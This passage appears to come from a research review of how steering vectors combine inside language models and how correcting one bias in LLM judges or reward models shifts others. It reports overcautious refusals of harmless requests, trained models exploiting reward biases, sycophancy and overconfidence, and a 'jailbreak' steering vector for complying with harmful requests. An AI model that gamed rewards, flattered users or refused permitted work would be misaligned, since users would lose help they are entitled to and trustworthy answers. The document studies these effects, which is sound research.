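The gains for one, two and three tones are also hard to compare. Each tone appears equally often in the singles, pairs and triples, so the average rating of unsteered text should stay about the same, but it rose from 3.80 for singles to 5.06 for pairs and 5.22 for triples. Perhaps GPT-4o mini rated text more generously when it scored several tones in one call. The researchers also chose the largest strength that kept the text coherent for each combination, so a vector may have been weaker in a triple than alone.

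Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. They used four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and three vectors: one for a language other than English, one for complying with harmful requests (a "jailbreak") and one for conciseness. They scaled each vector to length 1 and added it at a layer that suited it, with a strength chosen by testing that vector alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 with a strength of 4, and the other two at layer 14 with a strength of 6.

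Each combination's score averaged how well the outputs showed the intended qualities and how relevant they remained. Combining the language and jailbreak vectors beat written instructions in all four models, and so did combining all three vectors. Written instructions were easy to beat here, though, because the models often refused the harmful requests. Language and conciseness, the only pair without a jailbreak vector, generally did worse than written instructions.

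Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly perpendicular, as the language and jailbreak vectors were. The language and conciseness vectors had a slightly positive cosine similarity, but only in layers after those where the researchers added them. A small positive cosine should also make each vector's effect slightly stronger, so it doesn't obviously explain the weaker result for this pair.

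The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ghasemi and colleagues compared combinations of vectors with the gain from a single vector, while Kang and colleagues compared them with written instructions. A combination could lose half of each vector's effect and still outperform the instructions.

For strict requirements such as "answer in Spanish" or "use 10 to 50 words", combining behaviours through the input works much better than adding steering vectors. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained one artificial token for each requirement to have the same effect as a written instruction, then trained an "and" token to go between two of them. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B met both requirements, for pairs used to train the "and" token and for new pairs.

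| Method | Trained pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adding steering vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Two tokens side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% |
| Two tokens joined by "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% |

The vectors almost always failed, but this is weak evidence about how they combine, because they had broken the model's writing. Even the few outputs that met both requirements scored only 1.1 on a quality scale from 1 to 5.

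The token results may be more relevant to graders, whose cues are also part of the input. Swapping the order of two tokens changed accuracy by an average of 25.3 percentage points without the "and" token and 5.3 points with it. If cues behave similarly, the joint effect of a citation and an endorsement could depend on which comes first.

### Directions for two qualities at once

If two qualities add inside a model, the direction for both together should be a weighted sum of the separate directions. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight styles of thinking from Jungian psychology, which it treats only as convenient labels. Models played fictional characters who each had a score for every style. The direction for a style was the difference between the average activations for the ten characters who scored highest on it and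 the ten who scored lowest.

For a pair of styles, they ranked the characters by the sum of the two scores and extracted a new direction, u₁₂, in the same way. They then chose the weights w₁ and w₂ that made the remainder

r = u₁₂ − w₁u₁ − w₂u₂

as short as possible. With u₁₂ scaled to length 1, the average remainder over 12 pairs was 0.38 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 for Qwen3-8B and 0.19 for Gemma-3-4B. Using the directions for two unrelated styles gave 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38, and random directions gave 1.00.

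A remainder of 0.38 means the joint direction lies about 22 degrees from the plane of the two separate ones. The separate directions therefore account for most of the joint direction, though ranking characters by a sum of scores probably favours this result. The remainder could be specific to the combination, or noise from using so few characters. Extracting the same joint direction from a different set of characters would show how much of the remainder is noise. Zai and colleagues didn't test whether the fitted sum steers the model the same way the joint direction does.

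*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) studied cues in text and measured both activations and behaviour. Five models recommended films after conversations that hinted at the user's race, gender or age. Some conversations had two hints about one characteristic and two about another. For comparison, the researchers replaced the hints about one characteristic with neutral remarks and kept both hints about the other.

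Using both kinds of hint together changed the activations by largely a combination of the changes each kind caused alone. But the recommendations changed by 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate changes. This looks like clear evidence that the effects of cues can add inside a model and overlap in its output.

Part of the shortfall may come from the measurement, though. Yan and colleagues measured how much the plots of the recommended films differed from those recommended after a neutral conversation. Almost any change to a conversation could alter the films a little, and the measured difference can't be negative. The sum of two separate differences would therefore include this variation twice, while the joint difference includes it once. On another measure, the share of films that fit a stereotype, only a few interactions were significant, and they varied between models.

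### Why adding activations need not add effects

After researchers add two vectors at one layer, the activation still passes through all the later layers, which are nonlinear. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, analyse this mathematically. They first train a small change to the model's weights for each behaviour, then calculate how the activation starts to move as the strength s of that change rises from zero. This initial movement is the steering vector. For two behaviours, the activation up to second order is

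h(s₁, s₂) ≈ h + s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + ½s₁²q₁ + ½s₂²q₂ + s₁s₂q₁₂.

The first three terms are plain addition, and s₁s₂q₁₂ is the interaction. Kunda and colleagues prove that the error of plain addition is at most a constant times the square of the overall strength. Halving both strengths halves the intended push but cuts the limit on the error to about a quarter, so addition should be most accurate for small pushes.

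They also developed a way to combine the weight changes themselves, with an interaction term for each combination of behaviours. They trained these terms to make the behaviours' effects on the log-probability of the next token add up.

They tested the methods on three models, using all eight combinations of three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language). Combining weight changes with the interaction terms produced a requested style 79.9% of the time, compared with 78.2% for adding the weight changes alone, so the interaction terms made little difference. Steering vectors at one layer produced a requested style 46.4% of the time with the new method and 27.4% with contrastive activation addition. These averages include styles requested alone, so they don't show how much worse each method does when it combines styles.

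One source of nonlinearity is that language models typically rescale the activation to a standard size before each layer's calculations. Suppose the activation has length 1, and two steering vectors of length p are perpendicular to it and to each other. If the model rescales the sum to length 1, the component along each vector is p/√(1 + p²) when only that vector is added and p/√(1 + 2p²) when both are. With p = 0.1, the joint effect is 0.5% smaller than the sum of the separate effects. With p = 1, it is 18% smaller. Strong steering can therefore make two biases seem to overlap even when the effects of the cues themselves, at their natural strength, would almost exactly add.

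Very strong steering can also push the activation outside the range in which the model works normally. When Ghasemi and colleagues steered Qwen-2.5-7B towards pairs of traits by plain addition, the coherence of the text fell from 90 to 46 out of 100 when they doubled the strength, and to 6 when they doubled it again. The ratings for the traits also fell slightly.

This complicates the largest survey of pairs, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026). It steered Qwen3-8B towards all 171 pairs of 19 traits, adding both vectors at layer 20 and at the maximum strength tested. In some pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points out of 100 lower than when the model was steered towards each trait alone. This happened only when the model normally showed neither trait strongly.

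The two traits in these pairs might conflict, or adding any two strong vectors might be too much for the model. Replacing one vector with a random vector of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

### Steering a grader along two biases

The experiment that would apply most directly to graders is to steer one along two bias directions, separately and together, and compare the results with the effects of the two cues in text. Nobody appears to have published this. Researchers have steered graders along single directions, such as those for consensus and authority in Llama-3.1-8B. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) did so for self-preference in an LLM judge. Three of its four vectors reversed 97% of the verdicts in which the judge had wrongly favoured its own answer. But the vectors also disturbed correct verdicts, including many in which the judge's own answer was better.

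The experiment needs two sets of scores, each with its own interaction I. For the first set, the judge reads the usual four versions of an answer, with a citation and a note about consensus as the two cues. A neutral sentence should replace each missing cue to keep the length constant, as in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026). That study found no detectable interaction among three kinds of persuasive cue in an AI shopping assistant. For the second set, the judge reads only the plain answer, and the researcher adds the citation and consensus vectors in the same four combinations.

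If the interaction I is the same in both sets, it probably arises after the layer where the researcher added the vectors. If it appears only with text cues, the judge may combine them before that layer, or the vectors may miss part of each bias. If it appears only with steering, the steering may be unnaturally strong. To reduce that risk, the researcher should set each vector's strength so that it moves the score as much as the real cue does.

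The citation vector may also need to change when the consensus vector has already been added. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) extracted each new vector from activations that the earlier vectors had already shifted, and steering towards several traits was much less successful without this step. A similar test for a judge could extract one citation vector from plain answers and another from answers that already have a consensus note. If the two vectors differ by more than chance, the consensus note has changed how the judge represents the citation.

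The same experiment would work on a reward model, as long as the researcher adds the vectors well before the final weighted sum. Adding them right before that sum would make their effects add up automatically.

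## What happens to the other biases when one is corrected

If a grader's biases were independent in practice, correcting its length bias would not change the effects of position, formatting or expressed confidence. Researchers have reported several cases where it did. These cases are weaker evidence of interaction than they seem, because a correction can also shift the other biases when the cues are merely correlated in the graded texts.

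### Corrections for LLM judges

Sadman Kabir Soumik compared nine corrections on five judges in *Judging the Judges*, the 2026 study in which some judges favoured expanded answers and Claude favoured shorter ones. Each bias is scored from −1 to +1, as the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the version with the cue minus the share in which it preferred the other. The correction for position shows the judge each pair in both orders and records a tie if its two verdicts disagree. This correction changed style bias (a preference for Markdown over plain prose with the same content) by at most 0.06 and verbosity bias by at most 0.16.

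This result is only weak evidence that the biases are independent. The five judges had almost no position bias to remove, with scores of 0.04 or less. The verbosity score also comes from only 50 pairs, so a change of 0.16 could mean that eight pairs went from a preference for the longer answer to a tie. And swapping the order of the answers doesn't change the judge. If a judge never declares a tie, its score after swapping is the average of its scores in the two orders.

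An earlier version of the study reported larger side effects, partly because of a mistake in measuring verbosity bias. Soumik had scored verdicts by slot, as if the longer answer always came first, but it came first in only 34 of the 50 pairs. A judge that always chose the longer answer would have scored 0.36 instead of 1. Any position bias would also have counted as verbosity bias, so a correction for position could have seemed to change both. With the corrected measure, the side effects were smaller and less consistent in direction. (One of the paper's summary claims, that all the judges prefer concise answers, still contradicts the corrected scores.)

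The table shows the verbosity scores with no correction, with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and with a combination of reasoning, a scoring rubric and swapping.

| Judge | No correction | Reasoning | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
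| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Reasoning corrected style bias best, reducing it from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it also shifted the preferences of four of the five judges towards longer answers. GPT-4o went from almost no verbosity bias to a fairly strong one.

With 50 pairs, each score has a margin of error of up to about 0.28, so any one of these changes could be due to chance. Reasoning also changes how the judge grades everything, not just style, and Soumik suggests that elaborate prompts may make longer answers seem more thorough. So the table doesn't show that reducing style bias caused the shift towards length.

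A correction can succeed overall while another bias grows. The combination raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts from 58.0% to 69.5%, the largest gain on the MT-Bench benchmark. But Claude's style bias also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, and its mild preference for short answers became a mild preference for long ones, neither of which is visible from the agreement rate alone.

### A length penalty in training

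The biases that remain after a correction matter more in training, where a model can learn to exploit them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one bias in a reward model can push the trained model towards another.

In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, using rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The training method, GRPO, generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those with higher rewards than the others. To discourage long answers, they subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. They trained four models with each penalty, using different random seeds, for 600 steps.

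| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model must answer in its own words, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its answer is right. Training without a penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the changes that appeared when it was added. With a penalty of 8, the rise in confidence and the fall in TriviaQA accuracy were both statistically significant.

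Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the length penalty shifted the optimization pressure from length to confidence. A length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score confident answers more highly. That is plausible, but confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so most of the growth in overconfidence came from more wrong answers. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. Training for brevity might have damaged the model's recall in some other way. The loss of accuracy also seems to have varied a lot between seeds, as the 95% interval for accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

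The highest penalty also overcorrected the bias. Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, but the highest penalty made them 22 tokens shorter than before training. A milder penalty might have had smaller side effects.

Another experiment with the same kind of penalty provides some support. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, and traced the remaining problem to overcautious refusals. But they showed this only through examples and did not compare the model with one trained without the penalty.

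### How an additive reward can shift another bias

All of these shifts can occur even if the reward model simply adds separate terms for length and confidence. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

Let φ₁ be an answer's length and φ₂ its confidence, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Before training, the model's answers follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. The reward is g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂, which has no term that multiplies the two features, so their interaction is zero. Training multiplies the frequency of each answer by exp(reward/β), so the new distribution is proportional to

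exp(−½φᵀΣ⁻¹φ + gᵀφ/β).

Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same covariance and a mean of Σg/β. If both variances are 1, the covariance is ρ and β is 1, the new means are

length: g₁ + ρg₂
confidence: ρg₁ + g₂.

Suppose the reward model gives each feature a weight of 1, and a developer then sets the weight for length to zero.

| Covariance ρ | Length before | Length after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
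|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

In the first row, the model's longer answers tend to be less confident, so rewarding length lowers confidence. Removing that reward raises confidence from 0.5 to 1, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed. In the last row, longer answers tend to be more confident, so removing the reward for length reduces both biases. Penalizing length, instead of only removing the reward, strengthens the effect. If the weight for length becomes −1 instead of 0, confidence in the first row rises to 1.5.

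Lamparth and colleagues work out a similar case with a third feature, genuine quality, which has weight w. If length has weight a, removing the reward for length changes the average of the other biased feature by −ρa/β. With a = 1, β = 1 and ρ = −0.5, the average rises by 0.5, as in the table. The true reward changes by −σaw/β, where σ is the covariance between length and quality. Removing the reward for length therefore also lowers quality if the model's longer answers tend to be better.

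The effect of correcting one bias on the others depends on how features correlate in the model's answers before training. Lamparth and colleagues estimated one such correlation from 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the question. By the formula, a length penalty should therefore make models endorse people more. The training experiment showed no clear sign of this, but it measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, which is a different kind of sycophancy.

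Correcting one bias can also shift another when the reward is additive and the features are uncorrelated, because many training pipelines divide rewards by their standard deviation. If length and confidence are uncorrelated and each has weight 1, the standard deviation of the reward is √2, or about 1.41, and it falls to 1 when the developer removes length. If the pipeline scales the reward back up to a standard deviation of 1.41, the weight for confidence becomes 1.41, and the average confidence after training rises from 1 to 1.41. Genuine quality, if the reward includes it, would gain weight in the same way.

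If two biases interact, correcting one can also shrink the other, and the correction may be incomplete. Suppose length (φ₁) and confidence (φ₂) are uncorrelated and the reward is φ₁ + φ₂ + ½φ₁φ₂, so length earns more in confident answers. Training raises both averages to 2. If the developer removes only the φ₁ term, confidence falls to 1.33 and length falls to 0.67. Length doesn't return to zero because the product term still rewards it in confident answers.

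The product term also makes the length correction depend on the texts used to estimate it. Each unit of length appears to be worth 1 unit of reward in texts with an average confidence of 0, but 1.5 units in texts with an average confidence of 1. If the reward were a plain sum, both sets of texts would give the same correction. Estimating the length correction separately on hedged and confident answers would therefore be an easy way to test for an interaction, as long as quality varies with length in the same way in both sets.

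### What a benchmark can miss

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a model trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward. They ask whether true quality changed and whether the average of any untargeted biased feature changed.

| True quality | Other biased features unchanged | Another biased feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
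| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A separate category covers corrections whose outcome depends on the texts used to estimate them. The length penalty counts as harmful substitution when TriviaQA accuracy is used as the measure of true quality. The labels can mislead because a change in another bias counts whether that bias grows or shrinks. For example, both biases shrink in the last row of the Gaussian table, but the result would be labeled a contaminated success if quality rose and a substitution if it didn't.

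They then prove that a fixed set of test answers isn't always enough to distinguish these outcomes. They construct four cases with the same original reward, corrected reward, true quality and features on the test answers. The cases differ only in the model before training, but training leads to successful mitigation in one and to contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection in the others. The Gaussian table shows why this is possible, since confidence can rise, fall or stay the same even though the reward and the correction are the same in every row.

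So no score on fixed answers can guarantee that a correction will work, even if the test includes perfect quality ratings. Such scores can still be useful. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, a reward model's benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well it selected the best of several answers, and 0.61 with how well it trained a model.

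A second theorem is that measuring quality and the other features in the two trained models' outputs is enough to classify a correction. This is nearly true by definition, because those measurements define the categories. The practical difficulty is choosing which features to measure, because the bias could move to one that nobody is tracking. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and testing each correction on two different starting models.

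Sometimes a correction fails to remove even the bias it targets. A correction by Huang and colleagues (2025) fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts, but rose slightly among answers to the same prompt, from 0.10 to 0.12. Choosing the best of 64 answers to a prompt depends only on comparisons among those answers, so the correction removed a correlation that had little effect on the choice.

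### Removing a direction from a reward model

A developer can also correct a reward model by changing its internal activations. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this for five reward models. They used long and short versions of correct answers to find a direction for length, as one would find a steering vector, and then removed the component along that direction from every final activation.

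The effect on other biases follows from the weighted sum that produces the reward, R = w·h + b. Let p be the removed direction, with length 1, and suppose another cue moves the activation by d. That cue's effect on the reward changes from w·d to

w·d − (w·p)(p·d).

The cue keeps its full effect on the reward if it moves the activation perpendicular to the removed direction p. If w·p is 1, a movement of 0.3 along p lowers the cue's effect by 0.3, and a movement of −0.3 raises it by 0.3. The effects of cues that share a direction can therefore change together under a correction, even when their effects on the reward add.

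Fein and colleagues had some success correcting three biases (length, expressions of uncertainty, and the position of an option in a list). Their length results also show the effects of earlier corrections. An older reward model favoured wordy answers to mathematics questions, but several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to reduce length bias, penalized them. Some of these newer models preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Removing the length direction reduced the length bias in both cases.

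Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers made the reward models less likely to prefer them to wrong ones, lowering the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Removing the uncertainty direction reduced this drop in all five models.

Removing directions that represent stated confidence had mixed results. Skywork-Qwen-8B became better at preferring high confidence on questions it could answer correctly, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model from the length-penalty experiment, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13. The correction must have removed useful information along with any bias, so this model's preference for confident answers was partly justified.

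Fein and colleagues could not use this approach to reduce sycophancy without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models agreed with it 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Rewards were also weakly correlated with how typical an answer was of particular language models, which Fein and colleagues class as another bias that is hard to remove with a single direction. Self-preference could have a similar source, so it may be equally hard to remove.

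### Correcting several biases at once

If correcting one bias can strengthen another, a possible remedy is to correct all the known biases at once. Fein and colleagues removed the length, position and uncertainty directions together and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models.

| Directions removed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.1% |
| Length | 69.3% |
| Position | 69.3% |
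| Uncertainty | 70.1% |
| All three | 69.3% |

Removing all three directions lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with the 1.6 expected if the separate losses added up. This could be weak evidence that length and position share part of a direction, but the differences are too small to conclude much from, and the test was designed only to rule out losses of 5 points or more. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether removing one direction strengthened another bias. To find that out, the researchers would need to measure every bias after removing each direction separately.

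In principle, correcting a fixed reward linearly for one feature and then another gives the same result as correcting for both together, as Lamparth and colleagues point out. This no longer holds, and the order of the corrections can affect the result, if a correction is nonlinear or if the developer finds the second direction after the first correction has changed the reward.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, including several recent methods that treat many biases together. None reported enough to show that a correction had succeeded by Lamparth and colleagues' definition. In five, output quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these came from the survey team's own new tests. Twelve reported better outputs but didn't measure enough of the other biases, and the remaining thirteen didn't isolate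 the correction's effect on output quality. None measured confidence in the outputs of the corrected models.

CROME (Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), one of the better-documented methods, uses a language model to generate training examples that teach a reward model which differences matter, without a fixed list of biases. A model trained with the corrected rewards had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9%, compared with 52.4% for one trained with the uncorrected rewards, and its answers were about 4% shorter. When choosing among several answers to harmless requests, the corrected reward model picked refusals 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than the uncorrected one. That side effect is small, but the study tracked only two such behaviours in the outputs, refusals and length.

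Papers on other methods report less about untargeted biases. Umer and colleagues (2026) use a reward with several dimensions and a controller meant to stop training from exploiting any one of them, but length is the only other feature they report. C2PO, by Feng and colleagues (2026), targets stereotypes and structural shortcuts together. They measure accuracy on bias benchmarks and general tests, so their results don't show whether the model's ordinary answers became longer or more confident.

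In *Patterning in Practice*, the reweighting of training data that reduced style bias on RM-Bench had a much larger side effect. Accuracy on the easy comparisons in one safety category fell by 44 percentage points. The researchers traced the loss to training pairs that favoured a long, helpful answer over a short refusal. Giving those pairs less weight reduced the preference for length but also made the reward model favour refusals of harmless requests. Length and helpfulness went together in those pairs, so this could happen even if the reward model's biases simply add.
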